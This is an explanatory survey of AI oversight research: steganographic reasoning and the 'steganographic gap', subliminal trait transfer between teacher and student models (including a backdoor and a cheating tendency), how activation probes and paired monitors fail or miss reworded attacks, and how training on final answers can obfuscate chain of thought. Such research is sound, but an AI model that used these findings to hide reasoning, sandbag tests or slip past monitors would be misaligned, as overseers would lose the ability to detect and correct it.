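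In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One new photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey in the generated map, yet *G* reproduced the dots when it converted the map back into a photograph. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's local contrast, they found a fine pattern that a real map lacked.

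For example, *F* could give a map pixel the grey level 201 where the roof has a dot and 200 where it doesn't, on a scale of 256 levels. People wouldn't see the difference, but *G* can learn to detect it. If random noise with a standard deviation of three levels is then added to the map, *G* can tell the two cases apart from a single pixel only about 57% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The real code is more complicated but similarly fragile. Chu and colleagues added noise to the maps of 50 photographs and measured how much the reconstructions changed. The change nearly reached its maximum once the noise was 3/256 of the brightness range. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did little damage, so most of the information about the photograph must be in the fine, faint pattern rather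 than in the map's visible shapes.

They also edited a tree into a grass field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* drew both trees, but adding one of the changes to a different map didn't always produce a tree. The code is therefore roughly additive within one picture but depends on the rest of the picture, so an outsider couldn't simply compile a list of what each pattern means.

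*G* also contributed to the code. For almost any map, Chu and colleagues could find an invisible change that made *G* produce a photograph of their choice. The change they needed became smaller as training went on, which suggests that *G* was becoming more sensitive to faint signals. They propose a possible remedy, which is to give the map a fourth image channel where the extra information could go openly. Registers in image models similarly give extra information a place of its own.

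### What counts as steganography

The classical account has a sender, a receiver and an inspector. In a well-known example from 1984, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. The hidden content is secure if the inspector can't tell such messages from innocent ones. In the strictest version, both kinds of message *z* have the same probability distribution:

$$P(z\mid \text{hidden content})=P(z\mid \text{no hidden content})$$

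An inspector given equal numbers of both kinds would then be right only half the time. Weaker versions allow a difference if finding it would take too much computation.

CycleGAN's maps don't meet this standard, because comparing them with real maps shows that they hide information. Anwar and colleagues argue that no comparable reference exists for the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. To collect examples without hidden information, someone would already have to know which texts contain it. Ordinary reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so one model's texts can't serve as a reference for another's.

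A text's appearance is an unreliable sign of whether it contains hidden information, since strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training and normal prose can carry hidden content. If a scheme satisfies the equation above, no inspection of the messages can expose it, even when a reference is available.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues therefore measure what readers can do with a message. The receiver may know the code. A second reader, the sentinel, has similar abilities but doesn't know it. Both work on a task *X* with the right answer *Y*, first without the message *Z* and then with it. Let $U(Y\mid X)$ be the best average score a reader can achieve without the message, and $U(Y\mid X,Z)$ the best with it. The message's value to each reader is

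$$I_{\text{rec}}=U_{\text{rec}}(Y\mid X,Z)-U_{\text{rec}}(Y\mid X),\qquad I_{\text{sen}}=U_{\text{sen}}(Y\mid X,Z)-U_{\text{sen}}(Y\mid X).$$

This is 𝒱-information with a freely chosen score, such as accuracy, in place of the logarithmic penalty. The steganographic gap and its normalised version are

$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}},\qquad \tilde\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}}=1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

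Suppose the readers answer a set of questions with the following accuracy.

| Reader | Without the message | With the message | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Comparable outsider | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Weaker outsider | 30% | 70% | 40 points |

With the comparable outsider as sentinel, the gap is 30 − 5 = 25 points. The normalised gap is 25/30, or 0.83, meaning the outsider gains five sixths less from the message than the receiver does. With the weaker outsider, the gap is −10 points and the normalised gap is −0.33. The weaker outsider gains more than the receiver only because it knew less to begin with, so using it as sentinel could make a message with hidden content appear to have none.

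### Tests of the gap

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on language models that acted as both sender and receiver, writing reasoning and later using it. The tests had to simulate steganography because current models had shown only early signs of it.

In the simplest test, the experimenters enciphered a growing share of the words in the reasoning before showing it to the sentinel, while the receiver always saw the original. With a sentinel equal to the receiver, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. Because the experimenters created the difference between the two readers, the test confirms that the measure responds as it should, but not that it would find a code a model had devised.

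In the next test, models that had learned code words during training tracked whether a coin showed heads or tails. One model wrote *Sun* for heads and *Moon* for tails, and another could also use *East* and *West*. For a sentinel that had learned no code, the normalised gap was 0.70 with the two-word code and 0.92 with the four-word code. The gap with the four-word code was 0.29 when the sentinel already knew two of the words.

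The gap also shrank when ordinary models could reason about the text at greater length, because they worked out the code words more often. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to rewrite the coded text so that a sentinel could use it while the receiver's answers stayed the same. This nearly eliminated the gap.

Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write enciphered reasoning about a program with a secret input, then tested how well other models could extract the secret. The gap between models that could decode the reasoning and the sentinels monitoring it grew with the amount of fine-tuning. It was larger for sentinels based on GPT-5 than for those based on the older GPT-4.1, perhaps because the GPT-4.1 sentinels had more in common with the sender.

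The size of the gap can depend heavily on the task. A letter cipher leaves digits unchanged, so a sentinel could still use enciphered reasoning to solve numerical problems, and the gap stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to find remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" in the same kind of text. An auditor who tested only the numerical problems would have missed that the cipher concealed such remarks.

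The final experiment shows that information can leak even without a gap. A model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan from its summary alone. In the training data, the decision depended on the applicant's nationality, and a penalty discouraged the model from mentioning nationality in the summary. The model learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and got about 90% of the decisions right. Using the intended rule, whether income exceeds expenses, would have got 70% right.

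The untrained version of the model could read the tone just as well. With the summary, both versions predicted 88% of the decisions correctly, so there was no positive gap. The summary passed on information that the designers had tried to exclude, but any capable reader could use it. A gap of zero therefore means that the sentinel missed nothing useful for the task, but the text may still leak information.

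A positive gap doesn't prove that anything was hidden on purpose, since the sentinel may be less capable than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels to rule this out. The definition also requires each reader's best possible score, which the experiments estimate by prompting. The estimated gap will be too large if prompting brings out too little of the sentinel's ability, and too small if it brings out too little of the receiver's. A receiver that recognised the test could also do badly on purpose.

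To test a message for hidden information, the auditor needs a task with known answers and a safe way to replay the message to both readers. The test misses any effect that appears only after it ends. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that language models have much more difficulty learning to hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text than learning to hide short messages.

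### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text from another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal, for example cats.
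2. The teacher continues sequences such as *145, 267, 389* with more numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences. It starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Student models named the teacher's animal more often than before. Nief, Fu and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the 2025 study found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the 2025 study found the effect for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

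The trait is very hard to find by reading the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that the 2025 study could not identify it by using other language models as judges or by giving a model the sequences as examples in its prompt. The information became usable only through training, so measuring the steganographic gap with prompts alone would probably miss it.

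One explanation is that the same weights influence both the numbers and the preference. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, that start at 0. The numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*, and its liking for cats depends on *a* alone. Raising *a* to 1 makes the teacher like cats and also raises *a* + *b* to 1. The student trains only on the teacher's numbers. Each training step changes *a* and *b* equally, so the student matches the teacher's sum at *a* = *b* = 1/2, with half the teacher's liking for cats. If liking for cats had depended only on a third weight that doesn't affect the numbers, the student's liking would have stayed at 0.

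Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a more general argument of this kind. In simplified form, let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix *J* describe how the number outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. With a squared error and a step size η, one training step changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

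$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change. This holds only if both models have the same *J*, which in general requires the same starting weights. The argument also assumes the trait came from a small change in weights, but the teacher in the main experiment got its trait from a prompt.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) showed that traits other than simple preferences can transfer, including better letter counting, a backdoor, and a tendency to cheat in an agent environment, although the effect was sensitive to the exact setup. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the usual design produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed for a more complex statement, "AI is superior to humans".

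### Where the signal is in the numbers

Most of the teacher's numbers seem to reveal little about its trait. At most positions, a teacher with a preference for cats and one with a preference for owls would produce the same next token. Schrodi and colleagues used the term "divergence tokens" for the rare cases where the two would differ. In their experiments, students trained only on these tokens still acquired the trait, and leaving the tokens out of the training loss weakened or eliminated transfer.

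*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how concentrated the signal is. It compared each token's probability under prompts that express the trait with its probability under neutral prompts. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total difference in sequences from a teacher that loved owls, and 71% in those from one that tended to give malicious answers. These shares depend partly on length, since five tokens make up more of a shorter sequence.

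The frequency of each number can sometimes be enough to pass a teacher's bias to a student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number. They then built sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, so the order of the numbers carried no information. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the transfer from the teacher's own replies in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters.

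Earlier studies had shuffled the numbers across a teacher's replies and found that little transfer remained in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Models thus seem to differ in how much of the signal lies in the choice of numbers and how much in their order. A filter that looks for suspicious numbers might work for one model but not another.

### Whether low-rank training causes the effect

Many of these experiments train the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper alternative to changing every weight. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

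$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α scales the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 learns 8,192.

Nief and colleagues trained student models with LoRA at many ranks and found that transfer first rose and then fell as rank increased. In Qwen2.5-7B, a liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. Neither preference transferred with full fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

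Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the rise and fall to a shared learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but with their scaling, low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best, and transfer fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences, a student at rank 1 named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

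With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank tested transferred the trait strongly. Repeating a small dataset had much less effect. High-rank students trained on the same 10,000 sequences 40 times showed less transfer than students trained on 25,800 sequences twice. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model. Transfer therefore does not require LoRA, although a low rank greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

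Feng and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, which means limiting how freely a model can fit its training data. A low rank is one such limit, and a penalty on large weight changes is another. Adding the penalty at rank 256 raised transfer to about the level of rank 8 without a penalty. They suggest that learning a simple preference is an easy way to fit the teacher's numbers, and that a student with more freedom can memorise the sequences instead, but this explanation is still a hypothesis.

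Nief and colleagues also found that the trait may appear only in a familiar context. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt that identified it as Qwen. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the system prompt used in training, so their results don't contradict this finding.

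For students trained with Qwen's default prompt, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA update on and off at individual token positions. Switching it on only at the word *Qwen* in the system prompt preserved most of the effect, and switching it off only there removed most of it. So the learned preference enters the computation at a word unrelated to animals, and attention carries it to the answer.

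### Whether the models need the same starting weights

The 2025 study found no transfer between teachers and students with different base models, which fits the argument about shared weights. Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically with hard labels, where the student trains only on the numbers the teacher wrote. They used families of models that differ in initial weights, pretraining data, or both. For each animal, control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows the percentage of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

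| What teacher and student share | Pythia, students above all controls | Pythia, typical increase | OLMo, students above all controls | OLMo, typical increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

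"Data" means the order of the training text for Pythia and the choice of text for OLMo. In every row, far more students succeeded than chance would produce, so shared initial weights aren't necessary for transfer. But in Pythia, transfer is much weaker without them, and the strongest results there often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. In OLMo, models that shared only their data did slightly better than models that shared only their initial weights.

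Transfer between different models was more common with soft labels, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. It occurred in 26 of 30 pairs. However, these probabilities include those for animal names, which directly show part of the preference. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training loss, transfer fell sharply, and transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared.

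Tang and colleagues also found that the abilities to pass on a trait and to acquire one develop separately during pretraining. An intermediate version of Pythia-160M was a fairly effective teacher for later versions but a poor student. A model that fails to pass a trait to its own copy may therefore still pass it to another model. Transfer may also require only the last part of the two networks to match. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) cites work in which transfer survived changes to the hidden layers, or even to the architecture, as long as the output layers stayed aligned.

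Hadley and Gultepe still consider shared starting weights essential, because they think the signal has no meaning outside the network that produced it. If a teacher model that prefers cats outputs more nines because people say cats have nine lives, random noise in the weights should weaken that association and reduce transfer. If the numbers reflect accidental connections in the weights, noise should add more of these connections and increase transfer. When Hadley and Gultepe used the same noisy copy of a model as both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the second explanation, but it doesn't show that accidental connections are the only source of the signal or that different models never share any.

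Related traits seem to leave related traces. In Zhao and Zhong (2026), *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald. In 678 of 900 combinations of trait and training setup, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those a closely related trait did. Traits that changed the teacher's number probabilities in similar ways also tended to transfer to each other, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. This pattern is hard to explain if each trait affects the numbers completely arbitrarily. Because other traits can transfer too, testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait can miss much of what the student learned.

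### From numbers to images

A preference learned from numbers can also affect how a model represents pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL, which processes text and image tokens in the same language model. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a preference for an animal, a colour, a pattern, an art style or an everyday object. They measured how far the students' vectors for unrelated pictures had moved towards those for pictures of the preferred thing. For a preference for cats, a shift of 100% would mean that an unrelated picture's vector had moved the full average distance between the vectors for pictures of other animals and those for pictures of cats.

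The vectors moved towards the teacher's trait in 53 of 56 students. The average shift was 5.4% for animals and colours and 23.8% for patterns. The students' training included no pictures, and the part of the model that first processes pictures didn't change. The information therefore passed through the weights that text and images share, so the result doesn't show that number sequences could influence a separate image model.

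Amjith and colleagues also used the students as the text encoder of Qwen-Image, an image generator that normally uses the original Qwen3-VL. With a student that had learned a preference for cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a picture of a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. The increase was 9.4 points for leopards and between 4.2 and 7.9 points for owls, lions and tigers. Colours and art styles became at most 0.8 points more common.

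The students mostly picked up the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it. Students of a teacher that hated cats also produced more pictures of cats, by 7.8 points on prompts about a loved animal and 15.1 points on prompts about a hated one. The increases were larger for students of a teacher that loved cats, at 16.5 and 25.2 points. When asked in text to name an animal they loved, both groups of students named cats at similar rates, in 39% and 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

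Much of the effect comes from a single vector that a student adds, on average, at every token. When Amjith and colleagues added this vector to the original model without training it, the picture vectors moved about twice as far towards the trait as they did in the student. Adding the same vector at every token may also explain why animals appeared in the generated pictures but colours didn't. The choice of animal depends on the whole prompt, so a small shift at every token can change it. The colour of a dress depends mainly on the vector for the word *dress*, and a small shift at that one position isn't enough to change the colour.

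## What leakage means for monitors that watch one part

A monitor rarely covers a whole system. A probe usually reads one layer, and even a monitor that reads the entire transcript has no access to the internal vectors. Leakage can therefore cause two errors. A monitor can miss information that has moved to a part it doesn't cover, which lets harm through. This can happen when a hybrid concept model bases its decisions on unlabelled activations while its user checks the named concepts. A monitor can also detect a real problem but attribute it to the wrong part, because the part it covers holds information from somewhere else, and people then fix the wrong thing.

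### An alarm at a harmless word

Suppose an office assistant has a probe that detects attempts to destroy records. Early in the conversation, somebody writes *Wipe the audit logs tonight*. The line *Lunch is at noon* appears much later, and the probe raises an alarm on the word *noon*.

Let the score be the vector's component along the probe's direction, and suppose an alarm goes off when it exceeds 1. The word *noon* contributes 0.10. An attention head gives the instruction a weight of 0.3, and the instruction's value vector has a component of 4 along the same direction, so it adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.20. The total is 1.30, which sets off the alarm.

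A swap test changes one piece of text at a time and keeps everything else the same, including any replies the model wrote in between. The replacement should have the same number of tokens, so that the other tokens keep their positions. Here the harmless instruction has a value component of only 0.2, and *two* contributes 0.08.

| Earlier instruction | Word the probe reads | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
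| *Wipe the audit logs tonight* | *noon* | 1.30 | Yes |
| *Print the audit logs tonight* | *noon* | 0.16 | No |
| *Wipe the audit logs tonight* | *two* | 1.28 | Yes |
| *Print the audit logs tonight* | *two* | 0.14 | No |

Changing the instruction moves the score by 1.14, compared with 0.02 for changing the word, so the instruction triggers the alarm. If an operator deleted the line about lunch, the instruction would still be in effect.

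The test needs all four combinations because two pieces of text can act together. If the score were high only with both *Wipe* and *noon*, swapping either word alone would stop the alarm, and that word would seem to be the sole cause. The test also doesn't show what route the signal took, since words in between may have relayed it. Any two instructions differ in more than one way, so a tester should try several replacements.

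Some figures in Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, may partly reflect this kind of misattribution. Their Iris Cyber Probe reads one layer of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, and scores every token for signs of illegitimate hacking. A language model split the test conversations into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled them. At its more sensitive setting, the probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in conversations that also contained harmful ones, but only 0.80% of the chunks in entirely harmless conversations.

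The probe may have flagged chunks labeled harmless because attention carried the harmful request forward. But the probe also keeps a running memory, and harmless chunks in such conversations probably tend to be about the same subject. Some labels also seem to be wrong, because many of the flagged chunks looked harmful when Alfano and colleagues inspected them. A swap test could separate the effect of the earlier text from the other causes.

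Training labels also affect how well a probe locates harm within a conversation. Alfano and colleagues trained matched probes, one with a label for each chunk and one with a single label for the whole conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe with chunk labels scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests, and the other scored 0.641. The probe with whole-conversation labels was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947. A high detection rate for conversations is therefore poor evidence that a probe flags the right parts of them.

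### One position or all positions

A probe that judges a whole text has to reduce many vectors to one score. Let $h_j$ be the vector at position *j* of *n*, and let *w*, *q* and *v* be learned directions. Four common methods are

$$s_{\text{last}}=w^{\top}h_n,\qquad s_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}h_j,$$

$$s_{\text{attention}}=\frac{\sum_j e^{q^{\top}h_j}\,v^{\top}h_j}{\sum_j e^{q^{\top}h_j}},\qquad s_{\text{rolling}}=\max_t\ \frac1k\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} w^{\top}h_j.$$

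The rolling method, which takes the highest average over any *k* neighbouring tokens, comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

A last-token probe relies on leakage, because it can detect a harmful request at the start of a text only if attention has carried a usable trace of the request to the end. This can work well over short distances. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe built from the final-token vectors of two short dialogues, one in which the assistant says it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says it isn't. The probe almost perfectly separated the questions that a backdoored model would answer with insecure code from those it would answer normally. But Xiang's measurements showed that the trace of an early prompt fades in long texts.

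Pooling over all positions avoids this dependence but can dilute the signal. Suppose ten harmful tokens each score 8, and all other tokens score −1. In the attention probe, the harmful tokens each have a matching score of 5 and the others have 0. An alarm requires a result above 0.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.91 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4.40 | −0.87 |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.00 | 8.00 |

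The attention probe gives the harmful tokens 60% of the weight in the short text but only 1.5% in the long one. The rolling probe isn't affected by the length, but each additional window is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless window had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, and windows were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be about 1% for a text with 1,000 windows and 63% for one with 100,000.

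In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off when they built monitors for requests to carry out cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests inserted into very long prompts full of code.

| Monitor | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
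|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, highest single positions in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The windowed probe did almost as well when trained only on short ones.

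### Activation monitors in use

Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini, but the windowed probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Using Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide.

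Anthropic also combines a probe with a slower monitor. Its earlier system examined the model's outputs in isolation, which left it vulnerable to attacks that are recognizable only in context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a replacement that judges each response together with the conversation before it. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe on Claude's internal vectors screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This adds about 1% more computation, and the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. UNU's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges.

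Iris reads Beam's vectors as Beam writes. At the more sensitive setting, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and raised an alarm in 5.44% of harmless test conversations, many of them about security. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, detected 72.7% of the chunks. Iris raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Running it reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and required an extra chip for the probe.

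Detection doesn't always come early enough. In 2,828 conversations with harmful content, the first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586, and later in 795. The other 168 produced no alarm.

The memory in Iris mainly helps it raise alarms in the right place. A probe that scored each token's vector separately detected 92.7% of the harmful conversations, almost as many as Iris (94.1%), but only 83.3% of the harmful chunks. The probe did well on whole conversations without a memory because Beam's attention had already brought context into each vector.

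OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of monitoring for the company's internal model use. Above them are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders.

On a busy server, the monitoring software could also mix up requests. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that maps each row of a batch back to the right request and token position before a probe scores it. A mistake in this mapping could attribute one user's text to another user, even if requests are provably isolated in the model's graph.

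### Why clearing one module doesn't clear the system

After an alarm, an operator may want to remove the cause and let the model continue. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a malicious instruction, writes a plan, and keeps working. The table compares four ways to remove the instruction.

| What the operator does | Where the instruction's influence can remain |
|---|---|
| Deletes the cache entries at the page's positions | Cache entries at all later positions, and the text of the plan |
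| Empties the cache and reruns the full text | Everywhere it was before |
| Removes the page and reruns the remaining text | The text of the plan |
| Returns to the point before the page and continues from there | Files or messages that the agent has already written |

Emptying the cache fails because the text contains everything needed to rebuild it. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) rebuilt caches by replaying the exact tokens. Monitors trained on the rebuilt caches performed almost the same as those trained on the live ones.

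They also tested information that was never in the text. Two thirds of the way through Qwen3-14B, they either added a random vector to the residual stream at the model's answer or subtracted it. A monitor that read the cache from later positions could learn to tell which they had done. Deleting the answer's cache entries might not remove such a signal, but rerunning the text would, because nothing in the text recreates it.

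Only the last option in the table is guaranteed to remove the page's influence from the conversation. An operator can test another option by running the episode twice with different instructions on the page, applying the option to both runs, and comparing what the agent does next. If the random seed and the order of arithmetic are fixed, any difference means that some of the page's influence remains, but matching outputs don't prove that all of it is gone.

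Removing part of the network is no more reliable, because other parameters may have learned the same knowledge and later components may compensate for a missing attention head. A successful probe also doesn't show what to remove. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected signs of factual errors in seven language models, but shifting the vectors along the probed direction did not correct the errors in any of them.

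### Whether the monitor fails independently

A second monitor helps only if it catches cases that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this with pairs of models that judged whether the same claims were true. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates at which the two accept a false claim, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

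$$\mathrm{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two monitors fail on 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will fail on 0.5% of those claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will fail on about 2.5%, five times as many. At worst, the weaker monitor fails on every claim that the better one does, and both fail on 5%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these errors in 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. In their written verdicts, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. With probes on the models' internal vectors, the figure fell to 9.1%. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the written verdicts.

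Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy can outweigh a modest gain in independence. The share also varied widely between pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator can infer little about a pair's shared errors from whether its models belong to the same family.

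An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim, the operator can tell from the contradictions that the shared error rate is at least 6%. The operator can't detect the other four errors this way, because the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

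*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Combining different kinds of monitor may work better than combining different models. In tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the errors of a probe on the protected model and a separate text classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two text classifiers. This need not conflict with Gorbett's result, which compares probes with probes and written verdicts with written verdicts. All of the probe's input vectors come from the protected model, but the probe can still complement a monitor that reads text.

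The extra information in those vectors may be small. Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the original run, and others used reruns by the same model with a paraphrased text, a different chat format or an added system prompt. Monitors with the original run had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.96 to 0.98 in four models. Across all the experiments, the original run added at most 0.014 over the best rerun, so monitors could recover most of the useful signal from the text. The original run was notably more useful when paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour.

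Even very different monitors can make the same mistakes if they share context. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that three judges reading one document amount to one monitor. If an agent asks to pay a forged invoice, all three may approve it because the invoice looks genuine. Checking the payment against the company's own supplier records adds independent evidence, even if the same model does the checking. In the published designs the paper reviewed, monitors rarely had such separate sources.

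### Pressure on answers that reaches the reasoning

Developers can watch a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Training the model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to leave those signs out, so OpenAI proposed in 2025 to apply such training only to final answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that training only on final answers can still change the reasoning.

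One way leakage can happen is through the weights. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning.

The other is through the reward. Let *c* be the reasoning, *o* the answer, *R* the reward for completing the task, and *P*(*o*) the penalty for a bad-looking answer. A basic reinforcement learning update follows

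$$\big(R-P(o)\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(c)+\nabla\log\pi(o\mid c)\big],$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the text. The penalty multiplies both terms, so it also changes how likely the reasoning is. Suppose the answer looks bad 90% of the time after reasoning that openly mentions a shortcut, and 50% of the time after reasoning that doesn't. If the rewards are otherwise equal, open reasoning receives the penalty more often, and training makes it rarer. This happens even though no monitor ever reads the reasoning.

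The paper proposes a remedy for each route. "Mind and face" uses separate models for the reasoning and the answer, so that they no longer share weights. Reward targeting applies the penalty only to the answer's tokens:

$$R\,\nabla\log\pi(c)+\big(R-P(o)\big)\nabla\log\pi(o\mid c).$$

In two of three test settings, the remedies kept the reasoning easier to monitor than ordinary training did, with equal or better task performance.

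The evidence comes from small experiments. An earlier research note, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, used toy environments and found that a penalty on the answer could suppress content in the reasoning even when the task required that content. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind commented on the note that it tested only one task, and that the model could cheat on that task with little or no reasoning. The later paper added more environments. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen* reports that the effect can carry over to tasks outside the training set, including medical questions, although its graphs show the clearest examples from four runs.

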